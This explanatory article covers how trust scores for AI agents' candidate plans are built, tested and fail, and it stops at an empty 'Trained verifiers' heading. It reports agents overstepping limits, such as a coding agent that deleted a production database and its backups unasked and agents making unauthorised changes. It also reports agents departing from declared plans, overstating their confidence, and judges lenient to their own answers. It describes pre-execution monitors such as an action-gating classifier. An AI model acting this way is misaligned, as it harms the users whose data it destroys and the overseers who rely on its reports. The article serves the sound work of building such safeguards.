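# Trust scores for an AI agent's candidate plans: building them, testing them and how they fail

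## What a plan score is and what an agent does with it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, and reading the results before it acts again. Some agents draft several candidate plans for the same task. Before any plan runs, another component, the scorer, gives each one a number called the plan score, which some systems call a trust score or a safety score. The agent uses this score to pick one plan, to block a plan, or both. The scorer may be a second language model, a set of hand-written rules, a simulator or a mixture of these.

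Plans are scored in advance because some actions cannot be undone. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. In Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the founder says the agent was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for trying things out), hit a problem with credentials and tried to solve it without being asked. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions.

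The running example is a smaller case of the same kind, in which an agent must free disk space on a company server. It drafts three plans. Plan A deletes old files directly, which is the quickest option and the hardest to undo. Plan B moves them to an archive first, which takes time, uses storage elsewhere and will break any program that expects a file in its old place. Plan C asks the owner before doing anything. It does no damage by itself, but it frees nothing until the owner answers, and the disk may fill up in the meantime. None of the plans is obviously right, so the agent needs a way to choose.

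### From task to outcome

The agent first drafts its plans for the task. A scorer can only choose among these drafts, so it is useful only if they differ. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, had four models draft plans for a robot arm in 15 simulated scenes. One of the models wrote plans that were identical to the last character in 13 of the scenes, and every method of choosing among them gave the same result.

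A candidate can also be just part of a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses one prompt to get exactly three candidates for the next one to three actions from a model, with instructions not to include scores. It then uses a separate prompt to get a score from 0 to 10 for each candidate, with higher scores for steps that look valid and bring the goal closer.

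Ramesh and Huang's scorer first rejects any robot plan that is malformed, names objects that don't exist, or requires movements the arm can't make. It then gives each remaining plan a single score that combines softer criteria, including the arm's distance from fragile objects and another model's rating of how plausible the plan is.

Next, the agent applies a rule to the ratings. Ramesh and Huang use the most common rule of this type, best-of-N selection, in which the agent drafts N candidate plans and takes the one with the highest score. If no plan passes the hard checks, their system returns nothing, and the surrounding software must either draft again or call a person.

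Running the plan then produces an outcome, such as whether the task succeeded or whether anyone was harmed. The trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions and the results it observed, may not match the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models' own plans to a generic executor, which has the whole plan in its input but picks one action at a time. The study checked whether the plan's steps appeared in the declared order. With DeepSeek-V4, they did in 27% of runs on simulated household tasks, 45% on web pages and 25% on software repairs. The rate was lowest for long plans. On web pages, it fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for those of more than ten steps.

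An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan, but the outcome then results from actions that the scorer didn't read. Plan B might earn a high score for "archive, then delete", and the agent might find the archive full and delete without archiving.

Oota and colleagues also test an arrangement that avoids this difficulty. The agent drafts several plans and runs them all, and a language model judge picks the best of the resulting trajectories. The choice is then based on what happened and involves less guesswork. But this requires runs without lasting consequences, so it is unsuitable for plans that would make irreversible changes to a live server.

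### Ranking and gating

When an agent has to choose a plan before running any of them, the outcomes aren't known yet, so a plan's score can only be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the desired outcome. Agents use this proxy in two ways.

If a scorer gives plan A 0.55, plan B 0.80 and plan C 0.70, an agent that ranks the plans picks B. It would still pick B if all three scores were halved, because ranking uses only their order. Gating compares each score with a fixed limit, so halving the scores can change the result. A gate that runs any plan above 0.75 and refers the rest to a person would run B at 0.80 but refer the same plan at 0.40.

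A ranking also always puts some plan first, even when every candidate is bad. In two of Ramesh and Huang's robot scenes, their main model drafted no safe plans, so no method of choosing among them could have found one. They state that their score ranks the candidates and does not certify the chosen one. A gate is the natural remedy because it can reject the top-ranked plan.

Some systems combine the two uses. In one prompt from *LCO* (2026), a model receives several candidate actions and must return the index of the safest and most effective one, or −1 if all of them are significantly unsafe. This handles both uses in one step, but it produces no score that could later be compared with outcomes. Other systems only gate actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses a judge prompt to rate a single action on five risks, including how hard it would be to reverse, and return a verdict of allow, warn, block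 or review.

A gate of this sort is already widely used in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a language-model classifier that stands in for a human approver and reviews each tool call before it runs, checking for actions such as mass file deletion. It lets safe calls run and blocks risky ones. When a call is blocked, the agent looks for another approach. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier judges single actions rather than whole plans, so it would catch plan A only at the moment of deletion, without comparing it with plan B.

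Ranking requires scores that put candidates in the right order within one question, whereas gating, or deciding whether to answer at all, requires scores that mean the same thing from one question to the next. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) draw this distinction in *Score × Decoder*, using evidence from mathematics problems and a small language model, not from agents. One of their scores uses the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. That probability shrinks as the answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is right, so scores from questions with short answers can't be compared with scores from questions with long ones. In the instruction-tuned model, this score's rank correlation with correctness was 0.49 over all questions, but only 0.15 on questions where fewer than half of the candidates were right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*,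 consider this kind of problem especially likely with agents, because their trajectories vary so much in length.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which concerns the checking of scientific claims, proves that if predictions with lower confidence are never better on average than those with higher confidence, raising a gate's confidence limit cannot make the accepted predictions worse. So a correct order across tasks is enough to make a stricter gate at least as safe as a looser one, but not to determine how safe either is. An operator who can tolerate one failed plan in twenty has to know which score goes with a 95% success rate, and for that the score itself must be right.

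A plan score need not be accurate across its whole range, though. LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, studied agents that write a whole program of tool calls before running any of it, so each program is a candidate plan. A language model scores the program against a checklist, and the agent revises it until it reaches the top score or runs out of attempts. With Gemma-4-26B as the scorer, 87% of programs with the top score were correct, but the middle scores were badly out of order: 60% of programs that scored 0.6 were correct, and none that scored 0.8 were. This disorder doesn't affect the stopping rule, which depends only on whether a program has reached the top score. But it can lead best-of-N selection to choose the wrong program when no candidate reaches the top.

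### Discrimination and calibration

Ranking plans requires a score with good discrimination, which means it tends to put plans that succeed above plans that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. An AUROC of 0.8 means that a randomly drawn success outscores a randomly drawn failure four times in five. An agent choosing among plans A, B and C needs the score to discriminate only between plans for the same task. A scorer that only recognises easy tasks can reach a high AUROC over a mix of tasks without being able to rank those three plans. Within-task AUROC avoids this problem by comparing only attempts at the same task.

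Plan scores are calibrated when they match observed success rates, so 80% of the plans with a score of 0.8 should succeed. The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An ECE of 0.1 means that scores and success rates differ by ten percentage points on average.

A scorer can have either quality without the other. For example, two hypothetical scorers, Flat and Rosy, might score 100 past plans for clearing disks, 60 of which succeeded. Flat gives every plan 0.60, while Rosy gives 0.99 to each plan that succeeded and 0.95 to each that failed.

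| | Flat | Rosy |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the 60 successes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Score of the 40 failures | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| AUROC | 0.5 (guessing) | 1 (perfect) |
| ECE, grouping plans with equal scores | 0 (perfect) | 0.39 |
| Choice among plans A, B and C | arbitrary | a plan that works, if there is one |
| Gate that runs plans above 0.90 | runs nothing | runs everything, failures included |

Lin and colleagues point out that a predictor that always reports the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which cases will go well. Flat is such a predictor. Rosy is the better scorer to start with, because someone with a record of outcomes can recalibrate it by fitting a curve that turns 0.95 into 0 and 0.99 into 1, and the gate will then work. Recalibration can't help Flat, because it gives every plan the same score.

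Many plan scores are not probabilities. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) prompts a judge to rate the quality of plans from 0 to 3 and to ignore execution success. A solid plan with one minor flaw gets 2.7. Such scores may rank plans well, but we can't tell whether 2.7 is too high without measuring how often plans with that score succeed.

### What the word "trust" adds

A trust score covers more than the chance of success, because a plan can succeed at its task and still be one that nobody should have run. Plan A might free the space and lose nothing of value, but do so by changing files the agent had no permission to touch. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) therefore bases its Trust Score on checks of sources, timeliness and safety as well as on the agent's stated confidence.

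A plan score is one scorer's estimate about one plan, even though the word "trust" suggests a settled opinion of the agent. The same agent can get 0.95 for plan C and 0.40 for plan A within the same minute.

The same score can also mean something different when the plans are produced another way. LeVine and colleagues had Gemma-4-26B use the same kind of checklist to score a second set of programs, made up of five independent, unrevised drafts per task. Of the programs that got the top score, 77% were correct, compared with 87% for the revised programs. On travel planning, the hardest group of tasks, 13 sets of drafts contained a program with the top score, and the program chosen was wrong in all 13. The sample is small, but it shows that the top score does not guarantee a correct program.

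A single number also doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in a request, which calls for asking the user, from missing knowledge, which calls for looking something up or handing the matter over. Plan A might score 0.40 because "old files" could mean several things, in which case the agent should write to the owner. It might also score 0.40 because the scorer has no information on whether a backup exists, in which case the agent should check the backups.

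## Deciding which event the score should predict

A score of 0.80 for plan B might be the chance that the disk ends up with enough free space, that nobody loses a file they need, or that the first step, copying old files to the archive, works. These chances can be very different for the same plan, so the score has no meaning until the scorer's builder chooses which event it predicts. The event should be a yes-or-no question that can be answered from the record of a finished run. For the disk task, the question could be "If our agent starts from this plan, will the server have 200 GB free by tomorrow, with every file outside the old-logs folder unchanged?" This question combines success and safety, covers the whole run and applies to one particular agent, but another builder could reasonably make any of these choices differently.

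### Success and harm

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents complete a task but exceed their authority in doing so, using a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks the agent's changes against that list. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two of her emails have that subject. An agent that picks one without asking has exceeded its authority, even if it guesses right.

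Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, agents reached the goal 89.2% of the time, and 12.8% of those successes included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% includes runs on 45 ambiguous tasks where the agent should ask for clarification. These tasks have no goal to miss, so every run counts as a success. Without them, the share falls to 4.1%. Unauthorised changes also vary a great deal between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, so a score that predicts only success would rate them about equally, even though DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

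The choice of event can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed company policy, described the policy and the data truthfully, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed this test, depending on the model and the domain. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain success (68% to 61%) but lower on the stricter count (16% to 27%).

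A builder can also define harm too broadly. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with full marks on a related benchmark and found that, in 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent had written to the user and called a tool in the same message. This broke the rules but did not obviously harm anyone. A score for "breaks no rule" would be close to zero for almost every plan there, so it would not help in choosing one. The presence of danger is a poor definition too. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a risk is present from whether the agent's action is unsafe, since an agent may recognise a risk and handle it correctly. If the agent finds a file containing planted instructions while carrying out plan B and ignores them, the run should count as safe.

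Once the builder has defined success and harm, one score can cover both, or each can have its own. A score for harm alone will tend to favour plan C, which asks the owner and touches nothing, while a score for success alone may favour plan A. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) combines the two by counting a run as successful only if it passes every check on the task, so a correct final result can't make up for a forbidden action on the way. This combined event is sensible for ranking but less convenient for a gate. An operator might accept one failed clean-up in five but only one destructive clean-up in a thousand, and a gate with those limits needs a separate score for harm because a combined score of 0.80 doesn't show whether the likely problem is failure or harm.

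### Probability and expected loss

A yes-or-no event treats all failures alike. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and one that emails the wrong person, which may be impossible to undo. Both mistakes could be equally likely.

Expected loss accounts for the difference by multiplying the chance of each bad outcome by the harm it causes. Suppose plan A fails 5% of the time and a failure takes 200 hours to recover from, while plan B fails 15% of the time and a failure takes 4 hours. Plan A is more likely to succeed (95% against 85%), but its expected loss is 10 hours, compared with 0.6 hours for plan B.

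It is hard to get figures for how bad each outcome is. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether a change was authorised and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much damage it did. Cao and colleagues list as a limitation that their test disqualifies a run for any violation, however small. So a builder who wants the score to predict expected loss usually has to choose a weight for each kind of outcome by hand, and the ranking of plans will depend on those weights. It helps to have the scorer predict the probability of each kind of outcome and to apply the weights afterwards, because the builder can then change them without refitting the scorer.

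Even a good estimate of the loss isn't enough to decide whether to stop the agent and call a person, because it doesn't measure how much the person would help. Lin and colleagues use the intervention advantage, which is the expected result if someone steps in minus the expected result if the agent carries on. Asking the owner about plan B has a large advantage if the agent doesn't know which files are old, but none if the only problem is an unreliable network.

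### One step or the whole run

Much of the work on scoring steps comes from mathematics and other reasoning tasks with a single answer, where researchers train process reward models, verifiers that score each step of a solution. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a step's score is the probability that the step is correct, whereas in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) it is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. A valid deduction that leads to a dead end can score well under the first definition and badly under the second. Even in mathematics, correctness is hard to define after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a false statement counts as correct.

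Correct steps are even harder to define for agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) argues that long tasks have many valid routes, so several actions may be right at any moment and only the final outcome is a usable label. For example, an agent clearing a disk could reasonably start by listing either the largest files or the oldest. Hathidara therefore trains an agent to estimate the chance that the run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. A candidate plan is scored before the run starts, so its score should estimate the chance of success given only the task and the plan.

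It is better for the score to predict what happens when this agent starts from this plan, including any changes it makes along the way, than whether the plan works exactly as written. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they declare, so many runs never test the plan as written. Excluding those runs would bias the record towards short plans, which agents follow more often.

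The drawback is that the score now applies to only one agent. The evidence for how much this matters comes from reasoning tasks, where researchers often label a step by letting a model finish the solution from there. *Athena* (2025) notes that a strong model can reach the right answer after a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a right step. *SCAN* (2025) treats this as noise because its labels are meant to show whether the step itself is correct. This effect is closer to what a plan score should measure, provided that the model used for labeling is also the one that will carry out the plan in use. If the operator later swaps in a cheaper model, the old outcomes come from a different agent. Lin and colleagues expect a score fitted to a strong model's runs to be too optimistic about a smaller model trained to imitate it, but they found no study that had measured this for the success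 of whole runs.

### Where the labels come from

Someone or something must then decide, for each past run, whether the event happened.

Executed tests are the cheapest way to do this at scale. A script can measure free space after every run, and it gives the same result for the same disk state. But it checks only what its writer thought of. *CRM-Agent-Bench* describes checks that nobody declared as "absent rather than passed". The free-space script, for example, passes plan A even if the plan deletes last year's invoices.

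A test also relies on the agent's actions having taken place. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a simulated patient-record system in which requests to read data reach the system, but requests to write data are only checked for format and then reported as successful. Its designers documented this simplification, and whether it distorts any score depends on what the grading code reads. Still, anyone collecting labels from such a simulator could record a success for a prescription that never entered the system.

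Comparing the final state of the environment with the required one catches more failures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for business tasks such as returns and insurance claims. Its grader accepts any route to the right state and also checks for extra effects, such as a duplicate ticket or a change to an unrelated record. Some failures don't affect the state, so in 30 cases the grader needs a written yes-or-no question about the agent's last message, such as whether it revealed a hotel's confidential classification. The final state also reveals little about how the agent reached it. An agent that deletes a folder and then restores it from backup ends in the right state, but the label doesn't show the risk it took. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids this particular gap by examining every change in the trajectory.

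State checks can also reject valid solutions. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks in which the database check marked a legitimate alternative route as a failure. They also found accidental successes, in which the action never ran because the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed it.

Human reviewers can notice problems that no written rule covers, such as a breach of office custom. They are slow and expensive, so they usually check a sample of the labels from another source. They also see only the trajectory, so if plan A removes a file that the payroll program opens once a month, a reviewer who reads the record that day may find nothing wrong.

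An LLM judge can read every trajectory and assess things that a script can't, such as whether the agent misstated the refund rules. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 for this. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly drawn assessments, and about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as corrupt. Some false alarms came from wording, as when the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different. Checking the marked cases doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents under test and came out best, so part of its lead may be because the judge was lenient towards answers like its own.

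For rare harms there may be hardly any real runs to label, so Zheng and colleagues generate them instead. Their system writes a scenario with one unsafe action, then returns to the point just before that action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds another way. Rules and an LLM auditor filter out poor examples. Because the safe and unsafe versions share a setting, the scorer can't use the setting alone to separate them. But an action counts as unsafe only if the generator planned it that way and the auditor accepted it, so the data won't include dangers that neither model would identify.

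Any score fitted to a judge's ratings has the same limit, because it predicts how the judge will rate a run. For example, agents following one kind of plan might delete files and then write a confident report. If the judge passes 70% of these runs but only 40% of them did no damage, the best possible fit to the ratings still gives such plans a score of 0.70. More ratings won't correct the error, and a calibration check against the same judge will show perfect calibration. The error shows up only if someone labels a sample of the runs by other means. Plans that a gate has blocked are missing from every source of labels, since they have no outcome to label.

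### Why step scores do not multiply into a plan score

Many scorers rate single steps. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying those ratings can give the wrong score for a plan, even when every step score is correct. Suppose a plan has two steps that both depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the correct score for each is 1/2 and the product is 1/4, but the plan succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the step scores and their product stay the same, but the plan never succeeds.

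The step scores leave out how the steps depend on each other. For two steps with chances of success p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

P(both) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 when the coin makes the steps succeed or fail together, −1 when it makes exactly one succeed, and 0 when the outcomes are independent. With p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, each square root is 1/2, so the second term adds 1/4 in the first version of the plan and subtracts 1/4 in the second.

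Correlations between pairs are not enough once a plan has more than two steps. There is an exact formula for any number of steps T, which is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1) · P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) · … · P(step T | all earlier steps succeeded)

This is still a product, but each factor is a step's success rate over only the runs in which every earlier step succeeded. In plan B, the factor for "delete the originals" is its success rate after the archive copy has worked, which may be very different from its success rate over all runs.

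If each step of a ten-step plan succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If failures tend to occur in the same runs, more runs are free of failure and the probability is higher, up to 0.95. If each failure occurs in a different run, the probability drops to 0.50. An agent's failures are likely to cluster in the same runs, because an early mistake often causes later ones. For example, if each step after the first succeeds 98% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98⁹, or about 0.79.

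Lin and colleagues also work out how wrong each factor is. Let pₖ be the overall success rate of step k, qₖ its success rate after a clean start, and R the chance of that clean start. Then

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ·√(pₖ(1−pₖ))·√((1−R)/R)

where ρₖ is the correlation between step k and a clean start. The last square root grows as clean starts become rare. It is 0.33 when R is 0.9 and 1.53 when R is 0.3, so the same correlation does more than four times as much damage late in a long plan.

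They measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. A planning program calculated the number of steps still needed, and a step counted as correct unless it raised that number. Over the first 20 steps, the product of the step success rates was 0.49, while the actual chance of making no wrong step was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. The chance of making no wrong step differs from the chance of finishing the task, and these results come from one simulator. With a second model, the correlation was clear only under stricter definitions of a correct step.

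So dependence of this kind makes the product too low. In practice the product may well be too high, because the step scores are too high. If a scorer reports 0.95 for steps that succeed 90% of the time, the product for ten independent steps is 0.60, but the true chance that all ten succeed is 0.35. Lin and colleagues saw this in chains of four separate single-answer questions, not in agent plans. In the one setting with measurable dependence, overconfidence raised the product by about 0.47 and dependence offset only about 0.05 of that. If the product is far above the observed success rate, the step scores are therefore the first thing to check. Lin and colleagues removed most of the error by fitting a model on past outcomes to combine the step scores into one number.

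All of this assumes that one failed step ruins the plan. The result doesn't apply to agents that retry a failed command or draft a new plan. For example, plan B can still succeed if its upload to the archive fails once and works the second time. In the household runs, the assumption was nearly right. After a first wrong step, the agent got back to where it had been in about 60% of the runs, but only 8% to 10% of the runs with a wrong step ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, because the agent used many of its steps to undo the damage. With a higher limit, more of these runs might succeed.

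### Labelling a step by whether success is still possible

Another way to label a step is to count it as a success if the plan can still succeed afterward. A failed upload that the agent can retry then counts as a success, while deleting files that have no copy counts as a failure, even if the command ran without an error. With this label, the plan succeeds exactly when every step does, including retries. This also resolves the coin example with opposed steps. The plan can no longer succeed after step 1, however the coin lands, so the correct score for step 1 is 0 and so is the product.

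However, nobody can read this label off the step, because it depends on what happens later, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating the plan score. In mathematics, researchers estimate it by having a model continue from the step several times. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a soft label, which is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if any of them does. The hard label means "still possible", but it depends heavily on the number of attempts. From a position where the agent succeeds one time in ten, the hard label is 1 in 57% of cases with eight continuations and in 81% with sixteen. The soft label doesn't tend to rise with more attempts, but it estimates the chance of success, and multiplying these chances across steps would count the same risks repeatedly.

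Either label requires many extra agent runs. Eight continuations from each step of a ten-step plan make 80, and each needs a copy of the server that the builder can reset. Labeling every step with the final outcome of its run, as Hathidara does, avoids these extra runs. The builder can also use that outcome to check a score that the agent restates partway through. Choosing among plans that haven't started doesn't require a label for every step. Lin and colleagues suggest that with enough recorded outcomes it may be better to fit a score for the whole run directly. For the disk task, that means one label per finished plan and no multiplication.

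## Producing the signals: self-reports, model internals, judges, verifiers and simulation

After choosing an event and labelling past runs, a builder needs signals from which the scorer can predict that event. A signal is an input about one plan, such as the agent's own confidence or a simulator's forecast of free disk space. Before plan B runs, the scorer can use the task, the text of the plan, the state of the server and whatever the model computed while writing the plan. Command output, error messages and the agent's closing report exist only after the run. Many published methods depend on this later material because they score finished runs, so their good results don't show that they could choose among plans A, B and C in advance.

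### The agent's stated confidence

The signal that takes the least compute is the agent's own estimate of how likely its plan is to succeed. The agent is asked for a number and answers in a few tokens. This method works with any model, needs no past outcomes, and can be used before anything runs.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used stated confidence as a baseline for agents that answer questions by writing and running code. Its AUROC was 0.655 on simple factual questions, 0.593 on graduate-level science (GPQA) and 0.614 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. All three are closer to 0.5 (guessing) than to 1 (a perfect ranking). Stated confidence also tends to be too high.

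An agent rates its plan using the same knowledge it used to write the plan. If it wrongly believes that the server has a nightly backup, it can propose a plan that relies on the backup and then rate that plan highly. Asking for a new rating later in the run doesn't reliably help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured how well models predicted success on software repairs as they saw more of the run. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and GPT's stayed near 0.53.

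### Token probabilities and agreement between drafts

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The average log-probability of a plan's tokens is a signal that requires no extra model calls and is available as soon as the plan is written.

A plan's token probability partly measures the model's confidence in the wording. "Move the logs" and "transfer the logs" describe the same step, but the model splits probability between them. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, make this point about a single-answer task, copying facts from documents into a fixed form. They found token probabilities too overconfident and noisy to use in their score, and note that many services, including Anthropic's, don't provide them.

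*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) recalibrated the signal on past outcomes, then tested it on agents that work in a Linux shell, a database or Python. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, the recalibrated signal had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC of 0.520 was close to guessing. The fitted curve had captured little more than the average success rate of 36%, which makes this a real example of the Flat scorer.

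A builder can also have the agent draft the plan several times and measure how often the drafts agree. If eight of ten drafts archive the files before deleting them, archiving gets a score of 0.8. An agent that uses best-of-N selection already generates multiple drafts, but the builder still needs a rule for when two drafts count as the same plan.

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that every draft shares. The model that gave Ramesh and Huang identical robot plans in 13 of 15 scenes would get the top agreement score in all 13, whether or not the plans were safe. It also scores common ideas above rare good ones. If only one draft in ten proposes asking the owner, plan C gets 0.1.

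### Features of a whole run

An average over all tokens can hide one very uncertain moment. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which looks at how token probabilities vary over a finished run. It turns them into 48 features of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its level at the first and last steps
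- the shape of the run, such as the number of steps

A logistic regression then combines the features into a score:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)

The x's are the features, the w's and b are weights fitted on labelled runs, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model is simple because labelled runs are expensive. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities did worse, and their results varied much more. Once the builder has the labels, fitting and using the model takes almost no compute.

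On GPQA, HTC had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.614 for token probabilities from the last step alone. On HLE, it reduced ECE from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement on HLE probably comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, and recalibrating the stated confidence would also correct for that. The labels came from an LLM judge that agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample.

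Zhang and colleagues also applied fitted models to new kinds of task. A model fitted on multiple-choice questions ranked HLE runs as well as one fitted on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its calibration was far worse (ECE 0.504 against 0.031). Such a score might still rank plans but would be useless in a gate. They then fitted a model on seven sets of questions and tried it on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve planning and tools. It was better calibrated than a model fitted on GAIA runs (ECE 0.118 against 0.142) but worse at ranking (AUROC 0.647 against 0.686).

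Before a run, only part of this information exists. A builder can measure how confidence varies within the text of plan B, but there are no later steps to compare it with. This matters because the first and last steps were most often the strongest single source of information. Even after a run, HTC uses only the model's token probabilities, not what the tools returned. If the archive command silently skips a file and the agent continues confidently, the features will still look normal.

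### Internal activations

As a model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations may contain information that never appears in the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a plan's outcome from them.

Mammen and colleagues built two probes. The Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action the agent writes, averages them over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and applies a logistic regression. Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) instead measures how far the activations move between the task, the agent's reasoning, its actions and the feedback. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the agent, they compared AUROC for both probes with two signals based on token probabilities:

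| Signal | Shell | Database | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, recalibrated | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
| HTC | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.655 |
| LTD | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.646 |
| ARP | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.711 |

Across three models and three kinds of task, one of the two probes always had the best AUROC, but which one varied. For DeepSeek-Coder on shell tasks, ARP scored 0.650, below HTC's 0.698. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. Building such a probe requires access to a model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide. Activations also differ between models, so a builder who changes the agent's model has to collect new runs and fit the probe again.

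The activations for an action exist before that action runs, but ARP's average includes actions the agent wrote after seeing earlier results. A builder could instead train a probe on activations from the plan text alone to predict the outcomes of the runs that followed. Mammen and colleagues didn't test this.

Probes can also save money. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentSift* that checking attempts can use more tokens than producing them. One software agent used about 850,000 tokens to make 16 attempts at a repair, and the existing procedure for choosing among them used about 1,050,000 more, mostly because a language model reread every attempt. LatentSift compares each attempt's activations with stored activations from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed runs, adds the score of a linear classifier, and discards half of the attempts before the language model reads any.

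This cut the tokens used for checking to about 390,000, and the chosen attempts solved 60.1% of tasks, compared with 59.3% before. With a second agent, they solved 47.7%, better than with that agent's own verifier (46.6%) but worse than with a verifier built for another agent (49.7%). LatentSift is therefore a good way to save tokens, but there is little evidence that it chooses better attempts. It also can't be used on plans as it stands, because it uses the activations for tool results.

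### Judges, and prompts that argue against the plan

An LLM judge takes the task, the plan and some instructions, and returns a rating. It can rate a plan before the agent runs it, which takes at least one model call per plan. It can detect problems that are visible in the text, such as a step that deletes data without copying it first. It can't determine whether the archive has enough space unless the prompt includes that fact or the judge can inspect the server.

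*Guardian Angels in the Wild* compared judges' ratings of plans with people's. The ratings agreed on easy tasks, but the judges consistently overrated plans for hard tasks where safety was at stake. This is worse than overrating all plans, because the judges' ratings could still match people's well overall if most of the tasks tested were easy.

A judge asked whether work is good tends to look for signs that it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested a prompt that told reviewers to look for bugs and ways the work could fail before estimating its chance of success. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini but stayed at about 0.55 for GPT, so the prompt improved GPT's calibration but not its ability to rank successes above failures. The reviewers also took more steps,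 which raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

These reviewers examined finished code repairs. The same instruction is easy to adapt to plan B by asking a reviewer to list the ways the plan could lose a file that someone needs, check each one against the server without changing anything, and then give a rating. The improvement may not be as large, because the reviewer would have only a description of the change to examine.

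What a judge is asked to rate also affects which errors it catches. A method Goh and Mueller developed at the company Cleanlab sends the judge five prompts at once. Some ask for one rating of the whole output, some for a rating of every field, and some for a list of suspect fields followed by an overall rating. They found that a judge asked only for an overall rating overlooked errors in some fields, while one asked to rate each field checked them all. Their evidence comes from data extraction, but a judge that gives a plan only an overall rating could overlook a faulty step in the same way.

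### Trained verifiers

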